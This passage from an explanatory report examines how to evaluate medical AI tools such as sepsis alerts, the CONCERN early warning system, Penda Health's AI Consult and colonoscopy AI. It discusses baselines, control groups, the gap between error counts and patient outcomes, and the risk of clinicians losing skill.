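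A much longer baseline comes from Son Llàtzer Hospital in Palma, Spain, where an AI called BIAlert-Sepsis replaced a rule-based alert in 2019. *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* (Giglio, Macias-Fassio and colleagues, 2026) compared costs for 6,168 patients from January 2011 to March 2019 with costs for 1,871 patients from April 2019 to June 2024, excluding the pandemic. It did not evaluate the effect on deaths or errors. The average cost of an admission fell by 7%, from €26,517 to €24,630.

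Costs were already falling by €129 a quarter before the AI was introduced. The midpoints of the two periods are about seven years, or 28 quarters, apart, so if that trend had continued, costs would have fallen by about €3,600, nearly twice the actual fall of €1,887. The pandemic may have raised costs and hidden a saving, and the earlier trend could not have continued forever, but a simple comparison of the two periods can't show that the AI saved money.

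An interrupted time series analysis in the same paper estimated an immediate cost reduction of €1,550 when the hospital began using the AI, with a 95% interval from a €3,125 fall to a €24 rise. There was no clear change in slope before the pandemic. Afterwards, costs fell by about €2,000 a quarter, a rate that would bring them to zero in just over three years. Giglio and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the AI's effect from that of the hospital's return to normal.

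A patient-level regression in the paper estimated that the AI cut costs by 26% to 31%. This is far more than the raw 7%, mainly because costs were otherwise rising by 4.7% a year in this regression but falling in the time series. The forecast of a 528% return over five years is weak for a different reason, because its assumed saving of €1,801 per patient attributes the whole before-and-after difference in intensive care and ward use to the AI.

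### Rule-based alerts in four English trusts

Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025), in *Digital innovation in healthcare*, studied 718,000 patients with infections at four NHS trusts, the bodies that run English hospitals. None of the systems used AI. Two trusts introduced digital sepsis alerts that followed fixed rules, one used a paper checklist, and the fourth had no sepsis tool but installed a new electronic record system. They measured deaths in hospital within 30 days of admission.

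| Trust | What it introduced | Baseline | Odds of death after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Paper checklist, April 2016 | About 6 years | No change |
| B | Digital alert, May 2016 | About 3 years | No significant change |
| C | Digital alert, April 2017 | 7 years | Down 14% |
| D | Electronic records only, March 2019 | About 3 years | Up 27% |

The unadjusted odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after the tools arrived. At Trust A, the reduction was still significant after the analysts adjusted for the earlier trend, but it disappeared when they also adjusted for season and patient mix. At Trust B, deaths were already falling before the alert. Only Trust C still had a clear reduction, with an interval from 5% to 21%.

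Trust C also had rising deaths before the alert, so part of its gain is again the difference from a projected rise. The trend did reverse afterwards, which a projection alone can't produce. But the alert started in April 2017, the same month England changed its national guidance on coding sepsis. Honeyford and colleagues had tried to avoid problems with coding by choosing patients from a broad list of infections instead of a sepsis diagnosis, because they found that recorded sepsis rises when a hospital introduces a screening tool. Yet they suspect that coding changes, including the national ones, caused the apparent 27% increase at Trust D. The same changes could have affected Trust C.

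The control group was patients at the same trusts who had bleeding in the stomach or upper gut but no infection, so a sepsis alert shouldn't affect them. Deaths in this group did not fall significantly, which counts in favour of the alert at Trust C. However, the group was probably much smaller, and a real fall in a small group may not reach statistical significance.

At Trusts A and B, the tools were associated with fewer deaths among older patients but not younger ones. Trust A used paper, so digital technology can't have caused that pattern.

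### Bradford: the control hospital improved too

Bradford Royal Infirmary opened a command centre in 2019. Its screens, which run display software rather than AI, show staff how full the hospital is, which patients are waiting to leave and whose condition is getting worse, and refresh every three minutes. *Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* (Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) compared Bradford with the nearby Calderdale and Huddersfield hospitals, which had no command centre. The table shows average weekly deaths as a share of emergency admissions.

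| Period | Bradford | Control hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2018 (baseline) | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| July 2018–April 2019 (programme to improve patient flow) | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| May–November 2019 (screens installed) | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| December 2019–April 2021 (centre active, pandemic) | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| May–August 2021 (staff training resumed) | 1.1% | 2.9% |

The death rate fell by 0.4 percentage points from the first period to the last, both at Bradford and at the control hospitals. At Bradford, all of that fall had happened by the second period, before anyone installed a screen. Without the control hospitals, an evaluator could have credited the screens with cutting deaths by about a quarter.

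The paper's regression estimates larger falls, of 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points at Bradford and 1.3 to 3.1 at the control hospitals. A rate of 1.5% can't fall by 2.5 points, so these figures presumably measure the gap between the observed rate and a projected trend. A three-year projection from 26 weeks of data is not very reliable.

When Mebrahtu and colleagues modelled only the technology, they found no significant effect. The death rate changed by −0.5 percentage points when the screens arrived, with an interval from −1.3 to 0.3, and by −0.3 points when the centre opened. The intervals are too wide to rule out a useful benefit, since a fall of 0.5 points would be a third of Bradford's baseline rate. The control was also imperfect, because its death rate was twice Bradford's and its readmissions roughly doubled in 2019.

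### A comparison group for reading scans

Radiologists at two Beijing hospitals use AI to find lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer, on chest scans. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, analysed 185,044 scan reports to see whether the AI saved time, but did not measure errors. They compared chest scans with scans of other parts of the body, which the same 74 radiologists read without the AI.

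Across the two hospitals, drafting a chest report took 0.78 minutes longer after the AI arrived. Other reports, the comparison group, took 0.07 minutes less, so the estimated effect was a delay of 0.86 minutes. Splitting the data by hospital changed the result far more than adjusting for the comparison group did, as this table of average drafting times shows.

| Hospital and scan | Before AI | First year | Second year |
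|---|---|---|---|
| Anzhen, chest | 9.22 min | 8.46 min | 6.63 min |
| Anzhen, other | 7.36 min | 7.30 min | 7.39 min |
| Changgung, chest | 6.09 min | 7.18 min | – |
| Changgung, other | 7.70 min | 7.90 min | – |

At Anzhen, the AI was associated with a saving of 0.7 minutes a report in the first year and 2.7 in the second, compared with the other scans, and 1.37 over the whole study. At Changgung, it was associated with a delay of 0.9 minutes, which could be due to chance. Averaging the two hospitals, weighted by number of reports, would give a saving of about 0.3 minutes, but the combined analysis gave a delay of 0.86.

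The likely cause is a change in the share of reports from each hospital. Before the AI, 79% of the chest reports came from Changgung, where they were quicker to write than other reports. Afterwards, 75% came from Anzhen, where they were slower. Chest reports would therefore have seemed to take longer to write even if neither hospital had changed.

The time saved at Anzhen grew over time, so an evaluation that stopped after a year would have missed most of it. The baseline there covered only nine months, and the second year overlapped with the pandemic. Changgung has no second year of data, so nobody knows whether its radiologists also became faster.

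*Real-world before-and-after evaluation of AI support for lung cancer diagnosis* (Lee, Borah and colleagues, 2026) compared 12.5 months of activity at three US lung nodule clinics before an AI system was introduced with the same calendar months a year later, with no control group. New patients rose from 138 to 232, but the software finds patients in radiology reports and adds them to the clinic's list, and the clinics may have been growing anyway. Cancer diagnoses rose from 37 to 48, which could be due to chance, and the median time to diagnosis was 58 days before and 57 after. The company that makes the software did the statistical analysis.

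### Randomised trials of AI alerts

The strongest trial of an AI alert tested CONCERN, the model from the first section that treats patterns in nurses' record-keeping as a sign of worry. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers had planned a time series with a non-random control group, but found before starting that they could randomise. They randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive care units in four US hospitals to show staff the risk score or not for one year. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in April 2025, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

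Patients died in 181 of 33,024 stays with the alert and 265 of 27,869 without it. NEJM Journal Watch gives the rates as 0.55% and 0.95%, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. The raw death rate was 42% lower with the alert. After adjustment for factors including age, illness and time in intensive care, the risk of death at any given point in a stay was 36% lower (interval 22% to 47%).

Randomisation removes the need for a projected trend, but the trial still has weaknesses. By chance, only nine of the 37 units with the alert were intensive care units, compared with 12 of the 37 without. The analysis adjusted for this, but the units' death rates from the year before would help show whether the two groups started out equal. Patients also moved between units with and without the alert, which probably made its effect look smaller.

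The way the trial counted deaths is a bigger concern. The 181 and 265 are patients for whom death was the first bad event on record. A patient who died after an unplanned move to intensive care, a cardiac arrest or sepsis would not be counted. Unplanned moves to intensive care were 25% more common with the alert, so some of the apparent reduction could reflect uncounted deaths after such moves. Alternatively, staff may have acted sooner and the early moves may have saved lives. A count of all deaths in hospital would help to separate the two explanations.

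The rise in transfers to intensive care also makes the VitalCare result harder to interpret. A fall in transfers counted as a success there, but it can mean either that staff prevented crises or that they failed to notice them.

Smaller trials have mostly measured speed of treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a cluster-randomised trial of a machine-learning sepsis alert with 574 patients at a Thai hospital. With the alert, 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without it. In a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients, an electronic sepsis warning combined with a message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the warning group also spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks, a median of 24.1 compared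 with 22.5. Outside sepsis, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a randomised trial with 15,965 patients in which an AI read heart tracings and warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying. The trial met its primary outcome.

An accurate alert can also fail to improve outcomes. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013), patients whom the system flagged were almost nine times as likely to die as the others, but telling a nurse about them made no difference to deaths or transfers to intensive care.

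*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for a stepped-wedge trial of an AI alert in Korea. The trial will have the comparison group that the VitalCare study lacked, although VUNO, the company that makes the alert, is again involved.

### Do the gains shrink as the design improves?

The table compares the result an evaluator would see first with the result after allowing for an earlier trend or a control group. The resuscitation figure in the last column is the rough projection above.

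| System and outcome | Kind | Baseline | Control | Simple comparison | With trend or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitalCare, deaths | AI | 3 months | None | Down 15%, could be chance | Not possible |
| VitalCare, resuscitation calls | AI | 4 years | None | Down 25% | Down about 12% |
| COMPOSER, deaths | AI | 23 months | None | Down 8%, could be chance | Down 17% |
| BIAlert-Sepsis, costs | AI | 8 years | None | Down 7% | Borderline drop |
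| Bradford, deaths | Display | 6 months | Nearby hospitals | Down 0.4 points | No difference |
| Anzhen, drafting time | AI | 9 months | Other scans | 2.6 minutes faster | 2.7 minutes faster |
| CONCERN, deaths | AI | Not needed | Randomised | Down 42% | Down 36% |

Better-designed studies don't consistently show smaller gains. The largest reduction in deaths comes from the randomised trial, and the study with the longest baseline measured costs. *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection*, from Lausanne University Hospital, also found a gain when compared with a control group. Deaths fell among sepsis patients identified by an AI on wards that used its dashboards and a standard treatment plan, but not on control wards. However, the wards with the programme also began to record more sepsis, so their mix of patients may have changed.

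The comparison within each study is more informative because the patients and the outcome stay the same. Adjusting for a trend or a control removed the gain at Bradford and at two of the three NHS trusts with a sepsis tool, and roughly halved the fall in resuscitation calls. It more than doubled the gain at San Diego, because the model projected a rise, and made almost no difference at Anzhen. A simple before-and-after comparison can therefore overstate or understate the gain, and three months of baseline data isn't enough to tell which.

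These few studies can't show whether AI alerts work better than rule-based ones. The two evaluations of systems without AI had control groups, while three of the AI studies had none, so a difference in results could come from the study design rather than the software. Some developers of COMPOSER, VitalCare, BIAlert-Sepsis and CONCERN also helped evaluate them. Hospitals whose alerts had no effect may be less likely to publish. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies of emergency-department sepsis alerts in which the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert. Pooling studies gives a more precise average, but it can't correct biased baselines in those studies.

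## Do fewer recorded errors mean fewer people harmed?

Organisations that count errors instead of harm assume that the two fall together. If an AI catches 200 of the invented pharmacy's 800 faulty orders a month, errors fall by 25%, but serious harm could fall by anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how many of the four harmful orders it catches.

Two evaluations of the same tool show that error counts and patient outcomes can give different results. AI Consult checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. A 2025 study found fewer errors in the notes of clinicians who had the tool. A randomised trial that began four days after that study ended found no clear difference in the rate of treatment failure.

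### Green, yellow and red

Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and usually works without a doctor at hand. Whenever the officer finishes an important field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI has since replaced with newer ones.

The model returns a colour. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before going on, though the officer can still leave the decision unchanged. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a vomiting two-year-old whose blood test showed anaemia. The officer had diagnosed only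 tonsillitis, and added the anaemia after a red alert.

### What "left in red" counts

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode, logging alerts that the clinicians never saw, so Penda could work out how often it would have flagged their notes.

Its main measure was the share of visits "left in red", where the model's last reply was red in at least one category, such as diagnosis or treatment. In these visits, either a clinician with the tool left a serious alert unresolved, or a clinician without it wrote final notes that would have triggered one.

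At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were changing little. Some officers ignored them, and others saw them too late because the software was slow. Penda made the software faster, appointed respected colleagues to coach the officers, and told each officer their rate and how it ranked. The rate then fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at about 40% without it. The shadow-mode comparison makes it unlikely that easier cases or a general improvement at Penda caused the fall.

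The share of visits in which the model's first reply was a red alert also fell from 45% to 35% with the tool, but stayed at 45–50% without it. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers had learned from earlier alerts.

"Left in red" is based on GPT-4o's ratings of the notes, which are related to the quality of care but don't measure it directly. Physicians who later rated the notes found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment was left in red, 54% of those left in yellow and 34% of those left in green. For the choice of tests, the colour had no clear relation to the physicians' ratings. Ranking officers on the measure also gave them a reason to seek better ratings from GPT-4o, which they could sometimes get by rewording a note.

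The harm from hiding the alerts is hard to judge. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician in the group without the tool, who could not see the several red alerts it had logged. But an infant with low oxygen also died after red alerts in the group with the tool. This happened early in the rollout, when the alerts did not appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

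### The 2025 study: fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues compared visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. They report 39,849 visits in total, but their two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) lists 20,859 visits in the AI group, while Korom and colleagues report 20,589, so someone probably swapped two digits. The difference is too small to affect the results.

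A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main analysis covers visits from March onwards, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. OpenAI's models GPT-4.1 and o3 also rated the notes, using the same instructions. The error rates in the table are derived from the reductions the paper reports.

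| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with it | Reduction, physicians | Reduction, GPT-4.1 | Reduction, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 47% | 46% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 22% | 19% |

The study split the clinicians within each clinic, which makes its design much stronger than a before-and-after comparison. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were almost the same after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients.

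However, the gain reflects the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. In the first month, before the coaching, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, which could be due to chance. Clinicians without the tool didn't receive the coaching, so the study can't show how much of the later gain came from managers paying closer attention.

The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29, depending on the part of the visit. Random disagreement usually makes a real difference look smaller, so the true reduction in errors could be larger than the measured one.

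This may be one reason why the language models found a larger gain for history and treatment. Another possible reason, which Korom and colleagues raise, is that the clinicians had revised their notes to satisfy one OpenAI model, and other models from the same company then marked them. They also found that the models agreed with the physicians slightly more often than the physicians agreed with one another, but a rater can match physicians on most notes and still favour notes written with a similar model's help. The physicians' figures are safer to use, although OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and helped to analyse the results.

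Patients reported little difference. When Penda's staff telephoned eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (p = 0.23). Only about 39% of patients answered these questions.

### The 2026 trial: 2.2% against 2.0%

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial designed to measure what happened to patients. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such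 as a missed diagnosis or death. Two family physicians, who also did not know the patient's group, judged each reported event.

Among the 9,347 patients analyzed, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

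The notes improved again. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that physicians would rate the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

### How the raw and adjusted figures can disagree

The raw count is slightly worse with the tool, but the adjusted estimate is better. An uneven mix of sites can cause this difference, as it probably did with the chest scans at the two Beijing hospitals. The trial's two groups were spread very unevenly among the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. The 2025 study avoided this imbalance by splitting the clinicians within each clinic.

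An invented example with two clinics shows the effect.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clinic | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| High-risk clinic | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Both clinics | 90 of 4,500 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,500 (2.3%) |

The tool does better at each clinic, but it looks worse overall because two-thirds of its patients went to the high-risk clinic. The adjusted estimate compares patients within clinics.

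The trial's statistical model also allows each clinician a different underlying failure rate. If one clinician with the tool saw many patients and had unusually many failures, those failures would raise the raw total a lot but affect the adjusted estimate less. The published totals don't show which adjustment mattered more.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate, because the raw one partly reflects which clinics the clinicians worked in. But it depends on the statistical model, and its interval includes the possibility of no effect. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* described it as "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" and added that it was not statistically significant. The story did not mention that treatment failed for more patients in the group with the tool.

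Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimate favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it appears, because the clinics averaged only about 12 failures each. With so few failures, the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall one, so most estimates would favour the tool even if the clinics' own data provided little evidence.

### Did the notes improve more than the care?

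Reviewers who see only the notes can't tell whether a clinician forgot to ask about a fever or asked and didn't write it down. A tool that prompts for missing details can therefore reduce recorded errors without changing what happens to the patient. In the 2025 study, the largest reduction was in errors of history and examination, the part of the visit that depends most on what the clinician writes down. By the end, the median note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. In the trial, the record system let officers copy GPT-4o's suggestions into their notes, so the reviewers may sometimes have been rating the model's wording.

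The trial found less change in what clinicians did. Among feverish patients who might need an antibiotic, 42% received the right treatment with the tool and 46% without it. The trial also found no clear difference in malaria prescriptions or in diagnoses of high blood pressure and malnutrition. But the fever comparison covers only 315 patients, too few to rule out a worthwhile improvement. Spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, so prescribing may have changed a little.

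*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested the gap between notes and care more directly at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan, read a language model's comments and then revised the plan. A physician examined and treated the same patient, then rated both plans without knowing which was which. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and said after 95% of visits that the model had helped them provide better care.

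The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones. The revised plans left out needed medicines slightly less often, but included more tests that the physicians considered useless. Laboratory results also showed little improvement. About 11% of the patients tested for anaemia had it, and the health workers failed to order a test for nearly all of those patients, both before and after reading the model's comments.

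For 59 of the patients, academic physicians also rated the plans from the written notes. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower for the revised ones. The physicians who had examined these 59 patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could be due to chance.

This supports the view that reviewers of notes overstate the gain, but it isn't decisive. The researchers picked the 59 because the examining physicians had rated their original plans as especially harmful, or had rated the two plans very differently. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians thought extra treatment more valuable for these patients, and they may have been right, since they had more training. Also, unlike AI Consult's alerts, the model's advice came only after the health worker had finished a plan.

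Advice can also introduce errors. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a 2026 review of an earlier version of AI Consult, examined 1,469 records from 2024. The tool's advice removed all the risk in the clinician's first notes in 118 visits, but in 115 it included something harmful, and 67 of those harmful suggestions ended up in the final notes. Penda's own audit of 100 cases had found no harmful advice. At the review's rate of 7.8%, an audit of that size would almost certainly have found some, so the reviewers probably applied different standards or saw different kinds of cases.

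### How large a benefit could the trial have found?

The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Agweyu and colleagues write that failures were rarer than they had expected, but 2.0% is the rate they had assumed for patients treated without the tool. They were optimistic in assuming that the tool would halve that rate.

The 2025 study suggests a much smaller reduction in treatment failures. If treatment errors caused every treatment failure, and the errors the tool prevented were as dangerous as the rest, a 13% fall in errors would reduce failures by 13%, from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Detecting that reduction would take about 134,000 patients, according to the sample-size formula given earlier and the trial's own allowance for patients who share a clinician. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000.

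Errors surely don't cause every failure, since some patients get worse after perfect care. If an error only doubled the risk of failure, the fall in errors would cut the failure rate by less than 5%, from 2.0% to 1.91%. Detecting that drop would take more than a million patients.

The tool could do better than this if it mainly prevented the dangerous errors, as its red alerts are meant to. In visits with a red alert about the diagnosis, diagnostic errors were 32% lower with the tool, twice the reduction for all visits. But the trial could not have reliably detected even a 32% reduction in treatment failure.

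The trial's result is therefore compatible with the benefit that the 2025 study would predict, and also with no benefit. It is evidence against a large benefit, because the best case in the trial's interval is about 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients.

### Errors that do no harm within 14 days

Most errors in these clinics probably caused no harm that would show up in a phone call two weeks later. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in 57% of visits without the tool, but only 4.3% of patients were not feeling better after eight days. Even if all of those patients had received faulty treatment, more than nine in ten patients who received faulty treatment would still have felt better, assuming that patients who didn't answer recovered as often as those who did. Many of the errors, such as leaving out advice about follow-up, also rarely matter within days.

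Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's researchers, similarly argues in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have illnesses that clear up by themselves, so better decisions may change their outcomes very little.

Some errors cause harm much later. Untreated high blood pressure may cause a stroke years afterwards, and a needless antibiotic helps bacteria become resistant. A trial with a 14-day outcome can't measure either harm, but it can check whether clinicians handled these cases better. Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% for clinicians without it. Those with the tool started treatment in 17% of the new cases, compared with 24% for those without it. Both differences could be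 due to chance, but they give no sign of a delayed benefit.

Short-term outcomes can look better after worse care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that some patients felt better served when they left with the medicine they wanted. A clinician who follows an alert and withholds an antibiotic may therefore see more patients return with a lingering cough, and these cases could count as treatment failures in the trial.

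### Had the control clinicians already used the tool?

Neither study had a baseline from clinicians working without software support. Penda built decision rules into its record system in 2019–2020, and within a year adherence to guidelines had risen from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%, according to Korom and colleagues. In February 2024 Penda added the first version of AI Consult, which gave advice when a clinician pressed a button. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that its use rose from 4% of visits to 47% within eight months, for a total of 56,050 visits.

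Many of the clinicians without the tool in the 2025 study had therefore probably worked with an AI the year before. Shadow mode measured how often the new version would have flagged problems in their notes in 2025, but not how often it would have done so before they had ever used AI advice. These clinicians also worked beside colleagues who had the new version. One clinician thought that better notes were having "a ripple effect on non users of AI".

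The trial's control clinicians probably had even more exposure to the tool. PATH (2025), the health charity that sponsored the trial, announced it on 11 March, when half of Penda's clinicians were already using the new version. Enrolment began on 22 April, and 15 of the 16 clinics had taken part in the earlier study. If the trial assigned clinicians without regard to their earlier group, about half of its controls would have just spent up to eleven weeks with the tool. A configuration error also gave some controls access during the trial, but only for 45 visits.

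The trial measured the effect of having the tool switched on among clinicians who mostly knew it already, but a clinic considering its first AI checker needs to know the effect on clinicians who have never used one. If clinicians keep what they learn from the alerts, as the falling share of first red alerts suggests they might, the controls would have made fewer errors than clinicians new to the tool, and the trial would understate its benefit. The trial would overstate the benefit if the controls had come to rely on the alerts and did worse without them.

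## Can a baseline be recovered once the AI is in use?

An organisation that installs an AI without measuring anything first is worse off than Penda was, because it has no earlier figures at all. It could switch the AI off for a month and measure then, but the results may not reflect the old process.

### Why switching the AI off does not restore the old process

Switching the AI off for a month measures the error rate of the organisation's current staff and procedures, which may differ from the rate before the AI was introduced. Staff may have lost practice at the task the AI took over, or they may have learned from its alerts. Managers may have dropped a second human check that no longer seemed necessary. Some staff may never have done the work without the AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes an editorial warning that an AI could hide a trainee's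 lack of skill until the AI is taken away.

Suppose the invented pharmacy had never audited its orders before installing the AI. About 6.7% of incoming orders contained errors and staff caught 70% of them, so the true error rate was 2.0%. With the AI it is 1.5%, a fall of 0.5 percentage points. If staff have come to rely on the AI and now catch only 60% of errors without it, the rate in the month without it will be 2.7%, and managers will credit the AI with a fall of 1.2 points. If staff have learned from the AI and now catch 75%, the rate will be 1.7%, and the AI will appear to have cut the rate by only 0.2 points.

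### Nineteen Polish doctors, before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma, so this is not a catch rate. But if the patients remain similar over time, a fall in the detection rate means that doctors are missing more.

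Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using such software in late 2021, as part of a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others. They compared examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from AI-off days in the three months after, excluding the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

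In the 1,443 examinations without AI, doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before the centres adopted AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after adoption.

The detection rate was 25.3% on AI-on days. This was about three points higher than on AI-off days in the same months, but about three points lower than in the centres' own earlier record without the AI. Chance could explain either gap, but whether an evaluator saw a gain or a loss would have depended on which baseline they had.

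### Other explanations for the fall

Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, weeks after the AI arrived. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may withdraw the camera faster and see less. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers the study's lack of data on withdrawal times an important omission.

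The patients also changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower detection, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. The analysis adjusted for both age and sex, but it could adjust only roughly for why patients were examined, because more than a third had no recorded reason.

Most of the fall came from a few doctors. Detection by the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Detection by the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they started highest, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest this may be regression to the mean. That could explain why rates fell further at those centres than at the others, but not why the average fell, because nobody chose the starting months for their high rates.

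Budzyń and colleagues defend the short periods by arguing that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much on their own in half a year. Short periods limit slow drift, but they don't protect against a sudden change such as the suspension. Data from a few centres without AI over the same six months would have shown whether detection fell there too.

Even if the fall was real, its meaning is disputed. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be moving their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital does not preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly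 changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the missed growths were probably mostly less dangerous.

Three of the Polish study's researchers said in their reply to the letters that they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, also concludes that such studies do not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

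### The Norwegian follow-up

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors. Each doctor worked without the AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory result. The table compares these rates with the Polish adenoma detection rates.

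| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian study found no clear loss of skill, but it did not rule one out. For the six experienced doctors, the interval for the change in the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was gone ran from a 24% decrease to a 12% increase. A 24% decrease in the odds would mean the chance of finding a polyp fell from 28.3% to about 23%.

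The inexperienced doctors' 36.3% is weak evidence of lasting learning, because their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. After adjustment, the odds of finding a polyp were only 3% higher than before the AI was introduced. By the last phase, these doctors had also been in the study for almost two years on average, and would probably have improved with practice even without the AI.

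The conflict could be because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore fade once the AI is gone. If so, a pharmacy that turned its AI off for several months might gradually return towards its old error rate, while one that turned it off on alternate days would not. Neither study tracked detection monthly after the AI's removal, so the speed of any recovery is unknown.

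### Re-scoring records from before the AI

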